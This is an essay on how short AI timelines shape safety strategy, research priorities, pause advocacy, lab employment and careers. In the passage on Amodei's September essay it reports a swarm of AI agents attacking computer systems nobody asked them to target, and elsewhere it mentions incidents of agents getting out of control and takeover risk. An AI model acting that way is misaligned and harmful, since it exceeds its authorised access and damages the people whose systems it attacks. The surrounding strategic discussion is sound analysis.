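The growth figure is also uncertain. It comes partly from Todd's estimate that the number of effective altruists grew by 10 to 20% a year from 2015 to 2020. Money committed to the movement grew by about 24% a year over a similar period, excluding $16.5 billion from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. The movement could also shrink or lose interest in AI. Even if it does, governments and other charities may take up the problem, so a researcher's share of the total effort could fall even if their own community didn't grow.

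### With 2027 a few weeks away

When Forethought published the note, the end of 2027 was nearly two years away, roughly the short end of the range it recommended for work against takeover. In early December 2026, it is less than 13 months away. Many people now think the 2027 scenario is much more likely than they did in January, but they have much less time to act on it.

One outside review suggests that early signs of automated research may already have appeared. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, though it agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

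For a researcher inside an AI company, a higher probability probably matters more than the lost months, because they can start on something useful tomorrow. Someone who needs half a year to find a job and another half to become good at it could achieve almost nothing before the end of 2027, and no increase in probability makes up for that. The advice to funders has become harder to apply. It is even more difficult to spend money effectively before the end of 2027 than it was in January, but waiting until 2035 makes less sense if automation will probably happen long before then.

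The formula also treats the date as fixed, but companies or governments could delay it. Taylor's figures give a rough idea of what a delay might achieve. Suppose the risk of takeover is 50% if AI automates research in 2027 and 25% if it does so in 2035. The expected value of the future is then 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.105 for 2027 and 0.75 × 0.27 = 0.20 for 2035. Delaying automation by eight years would therefore add almost as much as the 0.105 gained by removing all takeover risk in 2027.

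The risk figures in this example are invented, and a deliberate delay might bring only some of the benefits of AI arriving late on its own. If companies kept collecting chips during the delay, AI could improve extremely quickly once it ended. China would have time to catch up, and a pause might last only a few months. But the possible gain is large enough to explain why Jurkovic and others who expect AI soon want a slowdown.

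## Which kinds of work a short timeline favours

People who expect powerful AI at about the same time can still make opposite plans. Dario Amodei, who expects extremely capable AI by 2030, runs Anthropic, one of the companies building it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic, warned that AI could kill everyone by 2030. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, criticised him for not saying what people should do about it. MIRI has mostly given up technical research to campaign for a worldwide halt, while some theorists still defend working on problems that would take people decades. These plans depend on when people expect powerful AI, how long they think safety research will take, and who they think will control the best AI.

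### Research that people won't finish

The obvious response to a short timeline is to choose research that produces useful results quickly. *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research* accepts that interpretability is more likely to have short-term uses, but it mainly defends agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for something to reason, make decisions and have goals.

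The hope is that a capable AI could continue a half-finished research agenda. A theorist who has spent years working out which questions matter can give it much narrower instructions than "make AI safe", and is probably better at noticing wrong answers. This argument applies even to someone certain that AI will arrive soon.

But somebody has to decide to use AI labour on the agenda. One commenter thought that if the leaders of an AI company don't respect a line of research, their AI agents probably won't pursue it, and the earlier work will be wasted. On this view, theorists should put much more effort into being credible and explaining how their work would help. Another commenter thought the most important things to prepare were ways to check an approach and evidence about whether it could eventually work.

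AI can already solve some mathematical problems that people couldn't. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) mentions that an OpenAI model solved a well-known open problem associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. That problem was stated precisely, but many of the questions in agent foundations haven't been yet. A theorist with a year left might do the most good by making one of those questions precise.

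The most detailed objection was that short timelines make this kind of theoretical research about ten times less useful. Theory takes time away from testing current models and from policy work. The theory may also be wrong, and handing it to an AI could then entrench a bad idea. Theorists also have an obvious motive to believe that their work still matters.

The critic gave no calculation for the factor of ten, but it gives theorists a useful test. If theory keeps a tenth of its value, a theorist should continue only if the work was originally more than ten times as valuable as the best faster project they could do. That might be true of a gifted theorist who would be mediocre at everything else, but it's unlikely for most people choosing their first research topic.

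Another critic called the argument "cope", arguing that the AI people want to help with the research would be untrustworthy and that safety research was too far behind to catch up. This objection applies to relying on AI for any safety research, fast or slow. The critic concluded that only governance could prevent a disaster, which is close to what MIRI had already decided.

### Why MIRI turned to advocacy

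MIRI had tried several kinds of work before. In 2000 its founders wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, but around 2003 they decided that it would be dangerous by default. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI concentrated on a new, engineering-heavy research programme. In December 2020 its leaders said the programme had largely failed, and they spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

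MIRI (2024) explained in a strategy update why it was putting policy and communications first. It thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent human extinction. It had also been surprised in 2023 by how seriously people outside the field took the danger. An article in *Time* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer opened a Senate forum on AI by asking the guests for their probability of doom. MIRI still thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to do so than any other plan that it knew of.

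Short timelines explain only part of this decision. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the autumn of 2023, their median forecast for the time until AGI was nine years and their mean was 14.6, much longer than the two or three years that people were planning for by 2025. The leaders had also given up on their main research programme before ChatGPT existed. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's best-known researchers, thought people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting alignment. Someone who believes that has good reason to want a halt even if AGI is 20 years away.

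A commenter defending the change suggested that they would be much less keen on government intervention if they didn't expect alignment research to take too long. The case for intervention therefore depended on how the expected date of advanced AI compared with the time alignment research needed, and MIRI was unusually pessimistic about how long the research would take.

Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed, writing in a footnote that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term. She expected to achieve more by persuading decision-makers at AI companies and building scientific agreement about the risks than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. A commenter thought MIRI had given up on theory too early, since perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment. The commenter thought a change of concepts could solve alignment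 within ten years, much as Einstein showed physicists that they didn't need the ether they had spent decades searching for.

This is a good reply to the claim that theory is hopeless. It helps less for someone with only one or two years, because nobody can ensure that a breakthrough comes in that time. Still, a few theorists cost very little compared with the whole field, and MIRI kept a little alignment research going. By mid-2024, readers of MIRI's June newsletter were wishing luck to a new agent foundations team separate from the institute.

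In a comment on MIRI's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a supporter of the change wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could become good at outreach.

MIRI's budget reflects the change. MIRI (2025) expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research, and it counted most of its governance work as research. Yudkowsky and Soares had published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and several members of Congress told MIRI that it had influenced their thinking. MIRI's fundraiser fell well short of its $6 million target, but two donors then gave $12.9 million, more than a year's spending, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

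MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect. A year after publication, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) reported in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that Representative Brad Sherman had held the book up in Congress. By that autumn MIRI was also citing calls for a possible slowdown from AI chief executives and more than a thousand employees. The campaign may have made those calls easier to make, but people inside the companies also had newer reasons, including a series of incidents in which AI agents got out of control.

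### Questions to leave for AI

MIRI didn't want to depend on AI to solve its hardest problem, but an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum recommended leaving much of AI strategy (the study of how AI's arrival might go and what people should do about it) until AI could help with it. The writers expected AI to eventually multiply the capacity for this research by 100 or more, and guessed that this might be about five years away, with a range of 1.5 to 15. A paper written today about a problem nobody faces until after that point will probably add very little, so they wanted researchers to start with the decisions that people must make earlier.

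They applied this to several subjects:

| Subject | Worth studying now | Mostly leave for later |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | Legal systems for living with superintelligence |
| Seizures of power | Coups that near-term AI could make possible | Coups that need much stronger AI |
| AI welfare | Early choices that would be hard to reverse | Exactly how companies should respond to AI systems' reports about themselves |
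| Deals with AI systems | Whether AI systems able to make deals will appear early | What goals would make a misaligned AI accept a deal |
| Space | Basic concepts, and coalitions around a few ideas | How to divide up galaxies |

Some work can't wait even if AI will soon think much faster than people. One commenter gave the example of monitoring for dangerous pathogens and building defences against them, which takes equipment and organisation as well as thought. Another, under the essay on long-term research, pointed to studies of ageing. An AI in 2030 might analyse the data very well, but it couldn't go back and take 20 years of missing measurements. Coalitions also take time to build, because people need to hear an idea and decide whether they trust it. The essay also recommended getting rough, low-effort answers to some later questions in case the expected help never came.

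The main disagreement was over how sure anyone could be that AI would do the work in time. Suppose studying a question now is worth V if nobody else studies it, but only V/100 if AI later does a hundred times as much work. If p is the chance that AI does so, the expected value is

(1 − p) × V + p × V/100

If the chance of AI help is 50%, work on a late question keeps about half its value. At 90% it keeps 11%, and at 99% it keeps 2%. The commenter who proposed this way of thinking noted that a person's best project on a late question might well be more than twice as good as their best on an early one, so a 50% chance of AI help wouldn't be enough to make them switch to the early one.

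The commenter thought a figure above 90% was hard to justify. AI companies might not give outsiders access to the necessary tools, AI might become excellent at engineering long before it was any good at philosophy, or people might need the answers earlier than expected to have time to persuade others. One of the essay's writers thought such a figure was often reasonable, arguing that someone living before the industrial revolution could have safely predicted that people would think much more about space before anyone reached the moon.

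A very short timeline doesn't obviously make it safer to wait for AI help. Fast progress brings that help sooner, but it also shortens the time between getting the help and having to use it. If AI goes from useful research assistant to superintelligence in six months, people may never read most of what the assistants write.

Assuming that doubling the effort on a question always adds the same amount of value, the sums also imply that a question with a 50% chance of later AI help should get half as much work now as an equally important one with no such chance. With a 90% chance, it should get a tenth as much. This would leave plenty of people working on late questions. *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) lists deals with AI systems and an early study of space governance with Toby Ord among Forethought's plans, although the forum essay's approach would postpone much of both subjects.

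### Making more time

Michael Dickens, the commenter who told Ord that specialists were hedging badly, doubts that either people or AI will answer the hardest questions soon enough. *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* (Dickens, 2025) lists some of the dangers that would remain even if AI reliably did what people wanted, including misuse, the welfare of AI systems, permanent mass unemployment and serious moral mistakes. Dickens doesn't expect much progress in the next ten years, because some comparable philosophical problems have seen very little in 300. He also argues that solving only one of these problems wouldn't be enough, since any of them could ruin the future.

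He considers using human-level AI to answer the philosophical questions before anyone builds superintelligence, but expects AI to be better at AI research than at philosophy. If so, AI would start improving itself rapidly before it had answered them. He also considers steering a superintelligence towards good philosophy, though he knew of nobody working on that full-time. He ends up preferring a pause because, although he doubts that one is achievable or would help, he doubts the alternatives more.

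In a comment under Ord's essay, he applied similar reasoning to alignment. The sooner AI comes, the less likely alignment research is to succeed before it arrives, so he wanted more people to work on delaying AI and relatively fewer on alignment. He added that this also depends on how feasible a delay is.

Arguing that people should make more time because research will be too slow assumes that the extra time will be long enough to matter. If AI is three years away, a one-year pause won't solve a problem that needs ten more years of research, but each extra year adds some chance of success when nobody knows whether the problem needs four years or forty. Alignment seems closer to the second case, because researchers learn from every new model. For questions that philosophers have failed to settle in 300 years, only an extremely long pause would help much, and Dickens admits that people might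 not use it well because most of them don't care about topics such as AI welfare. His conclusion is therefore stronger for alignment than for most of the problems his essay was about.

The forum user calebp thought that if people can solve these problems, human-level AI should be able to as well. He also thought that pausing at human level would help with misalignment, because people would have much better evidence that they could control human-level systems than superintelligent ones. This would still require a pause, but a later one. Another researcher wanted a global pause but had no idea how to help bring it about, whereas they could see at least some useful things to do about inequality and concentrated power. That's a sensible way for one person to choose a job, but if everyone who wants a pause chose this way, nobody would campaign for one.

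Some LessWrong replies to *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* in late 2025 were more pessimistic. One person expected AI to go from human level to superintelligence without pause, and thought alignment was still the most important problem because a superintelligence with good values would probably solve the others. Another thought a treaty looked infeasible under current political and market conditions.

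Those objections are weaker now. In September 2026, Amodei called for companies to improve AI more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

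He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for research on their alignment to reveal much about dangerous ones. With current models, he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, a year of delay reduces risk far more just before AI becomes dangerous than it would several years earlier, which is a reason to time a slowdown carefully.

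Amodei would let companies keep training models as long as they took enough time to make them safe, but MIRI wants a global halt. It compared several ways of governing AI and found that only a global halt avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe, so it drafted a sample treaty to show how one could work. Parts of Amodei's milder plan would also be difficult. Anthropic has committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but limits across the industry would need government support, partly for legal reasons, and a global agreement would need China. MIRI has collected Chinese statements since 2017 that show a willingness to discuss AI governance, which is encouraging, although accepting inspections is much harder than agreeing to talks.

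People who want a pause also disagree about whether to mention dates when they ask for one. Elmore thinks timelines make people panic and encourage them to quibble with the forecast. Someone who replied to her suggested that specific forecasts could have the opposite effect on people who vaguely assume that disaster is inevitable and they can only hope for the best.

### Working where the AI is built

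If nobody slows AI development and advanced AI arrives within a couple of years, people at the leading companies may be the only ones in a position to influence it. They can work on the newest models, and they are present when their company decides what to do with automated researchers. Someone who expects advanced AI in 2045 has much less reason to join today's leading company, which may no longer lead by then.

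Commenters on the essay about long-term research disagreed about how large this advantage would be. One expected that once AI could do research, companies would keep most of their computing power for themselves, leaving outsiders unable to compete. Another replied that several companies had plenty of computing power, and that if even one sold access to its models, outsiders could use nearly the best AI without persuading any company's leaders that their research mattered.

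A third person thought all the companies might stop selling their best models at about the same time, either because they feared lawsuits over cyberattacks or because they could make more money by using the models to run businesses themselves. Short delays could also matter more. If progress sped up enough, a company 90 days behind the leader might have a model as far behind the leader's as GPT-2 was behind GPT-4. METR found a much smaller speedup, with Anthropic's pace roughly doubling. At that pace, outsiders who wait three months for a model fall about as far behind as they used to in six.

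Insiders probably have an advantage, and it is growing, but people can get it without working for an AI company. METR's team studied unreleased models at Anthropic without being employed there. Amodei wants every leading company to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have, which would let some people see the newest models without helping to build them.

The usual objection to joining an AI company is that it speeds up the race. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of Ord's *Broad Timelines* doubted the claim that work assuming short timelines does little harm if AI comes late. The reader said companies such as Anthropic argue that powerful AI could come soon, so they should get to the frontier and make it safe, and then they push the frontier forward.

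Amodei defends building AI on the grounds that refusing would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments. He hopes that competing on safety as well as capability will make other companies follow. His September essay gives some support to both sides. A company that had stayed small wouldn't have the same standing to ask its rivals to slow down. But he also wrote that AI had begun to speed up AI development at Anthropic, so the company was contributing to the acceleration that worried him.

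A short timeline increases the importance of both the good and the harm somebody can do at an AI company, so it matters much more which job they take. If transformative AI is a year away, work that brings it forward by two weeks uses up about 4% of the time left. If it's 20 years away, the same two weeks are about 0.2%. A researcher who finds serious faults in a model before release may easily do more good than harm. But a short timeline counts against taking an engineering job that mainly makes training faster, unless the company's lead is itself what keeps people safe.

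### Pandemics and nuclear war

Short timelines have also changed how people think about dangers other than AI. The simplest effect is that other disasters have less time to happen before AI transforms the world. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic is 1% a year. The total risk is then about 18% over 20 years, but only 3% over three years. Someone who expects AI to transform the world in three years, and perhaps to provide much better medicine, might reasonably care less about pandemics.

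But AI could also make those three years more dangerous. If it helped terrorists enough to raise the risk to 6% a year, the total risk over three years would be 17%, almost the same as over the original 20 years. This is one reason people have tended to recast work on other risks as work on AI. Amodei lists bioterrorism among the dangers of AI. Jurkovic's 2024 estimate of the risk of nuclear war rested mostly on what he expected AGI to do.

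The clearest institutional example is EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors in effective altruism. It announced that it was closing its Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported work on pandemics as well as AI, and starting a Transformative AI Fund. The new fund is mainly for AI safety and governance, so a pandemic project unrelated to AI no longer fits the main purpose. Short timelines are a likely reason for the change, but a funder could make the same choice because it thought AI was the largest risk, whatever its timelines.

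Others have tried to persuade people to stay in their field but change their plans. One writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked people in every field to assume that AI would probably reshape the world within 10 to 15 years, then check whether their projects would still make sense. Someone replied that financial markets didn't reflect such a dramatic change and that clever people had often been wrong about the future, but agreed that people in other fields should think more about AI.

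There is little direct evidence that anyone abandoned a pandemic or nuclear project because of an AI forecast. The forum essay on which questions to leave for AI expresses uncertainty about whether AI would make biological risks severe early on, or whether people needed to start building defences now against a danger that would come later. Waiting to find out could be a serious mistake for defences that take years to build, because even a very capable AI would need factories, trained staff and functioning public health agencies to put its advice into practice.

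## Careers: starting now or training first

AI safety and policy also need trained staff, and training takes years. Someone who starts work immediately can contribute before transformative AI arrives, but perhaps not very much. If they first build career capital (skills, credentials, contacts and savings), they might contribute far more later, or might still be studying when the AI arrives. Ord's book poses a similar problem, except that a book helps only if it comes out in time, while a career can do some good every year.

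### A five-year doctorate

Suppose a graduate can take a job today and do 1 unit of good a year until transformative AI arrives, after which human work no longer matters. They could instead spend five years on a doctorate, do nothing useful during that time, and then do m units of good a year. People also learn at work, so m compares them with a colleague who has spent the same five years in a job. If the AI arrives after T years, and T is more than five, the doctorate is better when

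m × (T − 5) > T

With 20 years left before the AI arrives, a five-year doctorate has to make the graduate a third more useful to make up for the time it takes. With ten years left it has to double their usefulness, and with six it has to multiply it by six. If the AI arrives within five years, the doctorate can't make up for the lost time, because the student won't have finished it.

Since nobody knows T, the graduate has to average over several possible dates. The table uses invented probabilities that AI arrives in 3, 10 or 20 years. The late forecast is roughly similar to Ord's, and the other two are for people who expect AI much sooner. In the last column, a year of work does four times as much good if AI arrives in three years, because work may have more influence in early scenarios.

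| Forecast (3 / 10 / 20 years) | Good done by the job | Good done if the doctorate doubles usefulness | Multiplier needed | Multiplier needed with extra early leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late (20% / 30% / 50%) | 13.6 | 18 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Early (60% / 30% / 10%) | 6.8 | 6 | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Very early (85% / 10% / 5%) | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.6 | 9.8 |

Under the early forecast, taking the job is slightly better than doing a doctorate that doubles the graduate's usefulness. A doctorate that triples it is better than the job, despite a 60% chance that the graduate never gets to use the training, because they would do so much more good in the other 40% of cases. With the extra leverage, though, the job is better even if the doctorate triples their usefulness.

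The example is a bit unfair to doctoral students, who can do useful things before they graduate. Elmore saw people overlook this when they came to PauseAI for career advice and told her that a PhD was obviously ruled out. She organised students at Harvard during her own PhD, and she thinks a doctorate gives people authority, flexible hours and often some income. If a student does half a unit of good a year while studying, the multiplier needed under the early forecast falls from 2.3 to 1.6.

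In his 2025 reply to Elmore, Todd wrote that people could get about ten times more leverage by investing in career capital or by building organisations and movements, and that this could easily make up for the chance of being too late. A tenfold gain would justify the doctorate in every cell of the table, though only just in the bottom right one. But Todd claimed only that such a gain was possible, and he gave no data. Founding a successful organisation might well multiply someone's influence by ten, but most doctorates probably don't.

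### Planning for three dates

Ryan Kidd, who co-directs the AI safety fellowship MATS, had seen many people enter the field, become convinced that AGI was close and dangerous, and drop everything for research that might produce results quickly. He thought many of them lacked the skills or experience to achieve much in the time they expected to have. In *Aspiring AI safety researchers should ~argmax over AGI timelines*, written around 2023, he suggested that they write down how likely they thought AGI was in 2027, 2032 and 2042, what they would do if certain of each date, and how much each plan would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Then they should multiply each plan's impact by the probability of its date and work towards the plan with the highest result.

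Suppose a student gives the three dates probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and expects the matching plans to do 1, 3 and 6 units of good. The plans' expected values are then 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2, so the student should work towards the 2042 plan even though they think 2042 is the least likely date.

These sums leave out what a plan would achieve if AGI came at a different time than the plan assumes. If the 2032 plan would do just as much good with AGI arriving in 2042, its score rises to 1.5, the highest of the three. Kidd partly allowed for this by suggesting that people blend their plans, for instance by choosing quick research that also prepares them for slower research. It's safer to estimate what each plan would achieve for each possible arrival date, as in the doctorate example.

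The method also depends on how well people can guess their own impact, and several readers thought people do this badly. One reader often heard aspiring researchers say they were doing a PhD because they'd have basically no impact if AI came soon. The reader thought they drastically underestimated what they could do, especially in governance and outreach, which many hadn't explored. Another reader knew of a few people, generally with a background in machine learning, who had made useful contributions within their first year, and of respected senior researchers with only a few years' experience. If the student in the example could do 3 units of good by 2027 instead of 1, the 2027 plan would also score 1.5.

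The readers relied on people they happened to know, and people who failed in their first year are easier to overlook. A student can get better evidence by trying the work. One reply recommended doing an internship or publishing a piece of research before applying to graduate school, because some people find a doctorate lonely and unproductive. Another pointed out that frequently reviewing a plan doesn't help much if the plan never produces new information. Most students would learn more about their likely impact from a three-month project than from another week spent on the probabilities.

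Readers also worried that if everyone followed Kidd's advice and most newcomers chose doctorates, the field would produce less research in the meantime. Someone whose calculation only slightly favours a late date could also struggle to stay motivated. The example in the comments was a person who would have eight times more impact if AI came late but thought an early date seven times more likely. The late plan is favoured by 8 to 7, but with numbers this rough that's effectively a tie, and the person might as well choose the work they would do with more conviction.

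### 80,000 Hours makes a bet

80,000 Hours, which Todd co-founded, is the clearest case of an institution changing course and giving timelines as a reason. In 2025 it announced that it would put its proactive effort into helping people make the transition to AGI go well. Its staff thought AGI by 2030 was plausible, much sooner than most of them would have predicted five years earlier. They also thought that too few people were working on the risks, and that they had a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms became fixed.

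The charity had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, and its advisers already gave priority to people interested in AI risk, but the forecast seems to have made it narrow its focus to AI. It planned to do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and to set a much higher bar for new articles on other subjects. Older material would stay online, and the job board would still list some jobs outside AI. The staff went ahead with a book version of their career guide because it was nearly ready and they already had a publisher.

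They admitted that they were "taking a bet" that might fail, and that other causes would become more neglected as a result. They suggested that someone else could start a career service for biosecurity or nuclear risk. They also said that not everyone who wanted to maximise their impact should work on AI.

A commenter called Rocky was excited about the new direction but thought 80,000 Hours should have launched it under a different name. The charity had spent 13 years earning trust and a high search ranking, which a new organisation couldn't quickly match. Rocky also argued that short timelines made some other work more urgent. If transformative AI was five years away, people who had spent their careers on nuclear risk needed to do their best work now, whether or not they believed the forecast.

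A staff member replied that a separate website was still possible, but wouldn't settle what to do with the existing staff and site. They felt the existing site didn't show how urgent they thought AI was. They accepted that by focusing on AI they could lose some of their traditional audience, which might even reduce their impact on AI. But staying broad could mean missing new audiences and misrepresenting their own views.

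Rocky's argument is strongest for readers who won't work on AI regardless. If 80,000 Hours loses a future nuclear expert who would never have switched to AI, the AI safety field gains nobody. Because the charity influences so many first jobs, a mistake about timelines would affect many careers at once. Its staff planned to review their priorities after 2025. They could compare the number of people they helped into AI jobs with the number who would have gone there anyway, but the second number is very hard to determine.

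### Todd's advice in 2026

Todd discussed his 2026 book with Qureshi on the charity's podcast that May. When he visited the San Francisco Bay Area in February, he was shocked to hear people with some of the best forecasting records give a 10% chance that AI would automate AI research that year. He also cited Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028.

Even so, Todd wanted people to plan for different dates, not all for 2028. He described three scenarios for when AI would outperform people at most tasks. In the earliest, AGI arrives by 2029, in the latest, progress levels off for decades, and the third falls in between. He thought people should choose which to plan for partly by their career stage, because a senior government official already has influence to use and a new graduate has very little. Ord and Delaney recommend a similar division of labour.

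Todd also thought people could move into useful work faster than they expected. He said organisations working on these problems were short of people for management, hiring, accounting and communications, and that people without a background in AI could often move into these roles, or into policy, within a couple of months. A manager with ten years' experience could therefore use their career capital straight away instead of starting again as a junior researcher.

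His fairly cautious advice on skills was to start from what is valuable now and then adjust for what AI will probably change. A student who could become a consultant shouldn't train as a plumber just because AI will probably automate office work first, since the pay gap is still large and could take a long time to close. He suggested the student look for office work that depends more on management or social skills, then move again as the most valuable skills change.

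### Waiting for an opening in policy

Policy workers may have much less control over when their work matters. In the summer of 2026, a forum writer advised them to stop expecting their impact to build up steadily over 30 years, because most of it might come from a few openings that nobody can predict. The writer compared this with March 2020, when governments suddenly needed pandemic plans. Some of the people who mattered most had spent years writing such plans, while others had no special preparation but were well placed and reacted quickly.

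The writer therefore recommended preparing proposals now while keeping the contacts and free time needed to act when an opening appears. They also suggested running many small experiments and retrying ideas that had failed, since an audience that ignored a proposal in March might be interested by August. On these assumptions, it seemed "insane" to spend six years on a PhD before doing anything useful.

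That last judgement is harsher than the writer's forecast justifies. They gave only about a 10% chance that AI could improve itself without human help within a year, and thought four years more likely. The pandemic example also supports long preparation, because somebody had to write the plans. But it counts against preparation that leaves a person unable to respond, such as a job with no contact with government and no way to take a few months off.

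The writer had seen many people go from knowing very little to being a top expert in a narrow area of AI policy within 12 months. This is plausible because some areas are so new that nobody has more than a couple of years' head start. But the writer didn't say how many others had tried. Someone who can take a year out of their profession should look for people who tried the same move and failed, as well as those who succeeded.

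### Students and people in mid-career

Kidd's newcomers and Elmore's would-be doctoral students are reasonably good evidence that short timelines put some people off long training. We can't tell from them how many students have left university or never applied, because neither Kidd nor Elmore gave a count, and people who seek advice from an AI safety programme or a protest group are unlikely to be typical students.

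Some students can take a year's leave from university instead of dropping out. They give up much less that way, and they learn whether anyone will pay for their work. A student two years into a five-year doctorate needs only three more years to earn the credential, while a new applicant needs five. Even under the early forecast in the table, some students should therefore finish a doctorate that they would be wrong to start now.

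People in mid-career have also made the opposite move, leaving companies where they could work on the newest models. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research there, left the same year and later founded AVERI, which aims to check AI companies' safety measures from outside. Brundage said companies shouldn't mark their own homework. His argument for outside auditors would hold whether AGI was three years away or 20, though it is more urgent if AGI is close.

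### Why people left AI companies in 2026

According to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026), at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within about a week in February, for different reasons. Mrinank Sharma, who headed a safety team at Anthropic, warned colleagues that "the world is in peril". He didn't say exactly why he was leaving, but he wrote about how hard it was to let values govern actions (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI after it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, which has little to do with when AGI will arrive.

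Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September attracted much more attention. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his statement, which said that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards AI that improves itself. He said people at OpenAI hadn't taken in how much was at stake, while people at Anthropic had, but believed they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

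Timing was clearly part of Coxon's decision. The Chinese newsletter 不懂经 (2026), in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*, retold interviews that *New York Magazine* had published with eight former employees of leading AI companies, including him. He feared that the next model his team trained, or at the latest the one after it, might come up with research ideas as good as his own. He decided to leave after discussing the following year's plans with Anthropic's head of research. Some of the people involved no longer expected government regulation to arrive in time, and thought international cooperation was even less likely to.

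He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but he expected the pressure to race to make companies cut corners. He distrusted the plan and what he thought would follow from it. With 20 years to go, he might have had time to argue for a different plan, so the short timeline probably made his distrust more urgent.

He left after four months, two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held shares in OpenAI. Giving up that much money makes his sincerity easier to believe, but it doesn't make his forecast more accurate. He hadn't planned his career around a date. He knew he wanted to quit and tell people why, but had no idea what he would do next.

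Fear of an early catastrophe doesn't fully explain who leaves. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within ten years and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, confirmed much of what Coxon had said. Both were still working at Anthropic. One likely reason is that their jobs are to make models safer, while Coxon's job in pretraining was to make them more capable. People in these two roles could sensibly make opposite choices even if they share the same forecast.

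David Robinson's departure from OpenAI had more to do with how the company worked. He spent three and a half years there and was responsible for the safety reports on 12 model releases. According to 不懂经, he complained that he and his colleagues went from one release to the next with little time to consider fundamental changes. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). A company that fixes problems only after release becomes more dangerous as its models improve, even if they improve slowly.

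The other former employees in the magazine's interviews had left in different years. Some objected to military work, and others thought they could study unemployment better from outside. Kokotajlo complained that OpenAI's leaders listened politely to everyone's concerns, agreed, and then did nothing. 不懂经 concluded that most of these people had known about the danger when they joined, and that their trust in the leaders had changed. That explanation fits most of the cases better than a sudden change in timelines, although eight people who agreed to talk to a magazine can't represent everyone who left.

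### Many fellows and few jobs

Someone who decides to start immediately needs somewhere to work. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022. Technical research had doubled to 600, while governance, advocacy and other non-technical work had grown fivefold to 500. These figures are probably too low, since one reader thought dozens of organisations were missing and McAleese said he hadn't come across the ones the reader named.

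Fellowships, which typically last a few months and pair newcomers with experienced researchers, have become the usual way into the field. A forum writer studying the field's hiring expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the number of full-time workers McAleese had counted a year earlier. The two numbers aren't directly comparable, because fellowships are short and some are part-time. But the field would have to grow extremely fast to give most of those fellows permanent jobs.

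Getting a fellowship is also difficult. Pivotal, a research fellowship, accepts about 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes accept 1 to 5%. MATS accepted about 15% around 2024 and 4 to 7% more recently. These rates understate a strong candidate's chances, because one person may apply to many programmes. Ten applications with a 3% chance each would give someone a 26% chance of at least one place if the results were independent, but they aren't, since selectors often look for the same things.

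MATS has expanded to meet some of the demand, moving to three fellowships a year in 2026. For its ten-week autumn programme, it offered fellows $5,000 a month, housing and a budget for computing power. It also added a track for people who want to found organisations.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay read the profiles of 647 alumni and current participants from nine fellowships. He found that 21.5% had done another of these fellowships at some point, and 11.1% had done one afterwards. The share who did another afterwards was 6.9% for the MATS fellowship but about 20% for ERA and Talos. Clay thought this wasn't very efficient. A second fellowship could be a step up, but it could also mean that the first one didn't lead to a job. Some of the 647 were still on their first fellowship, so the final share will probably be higher.

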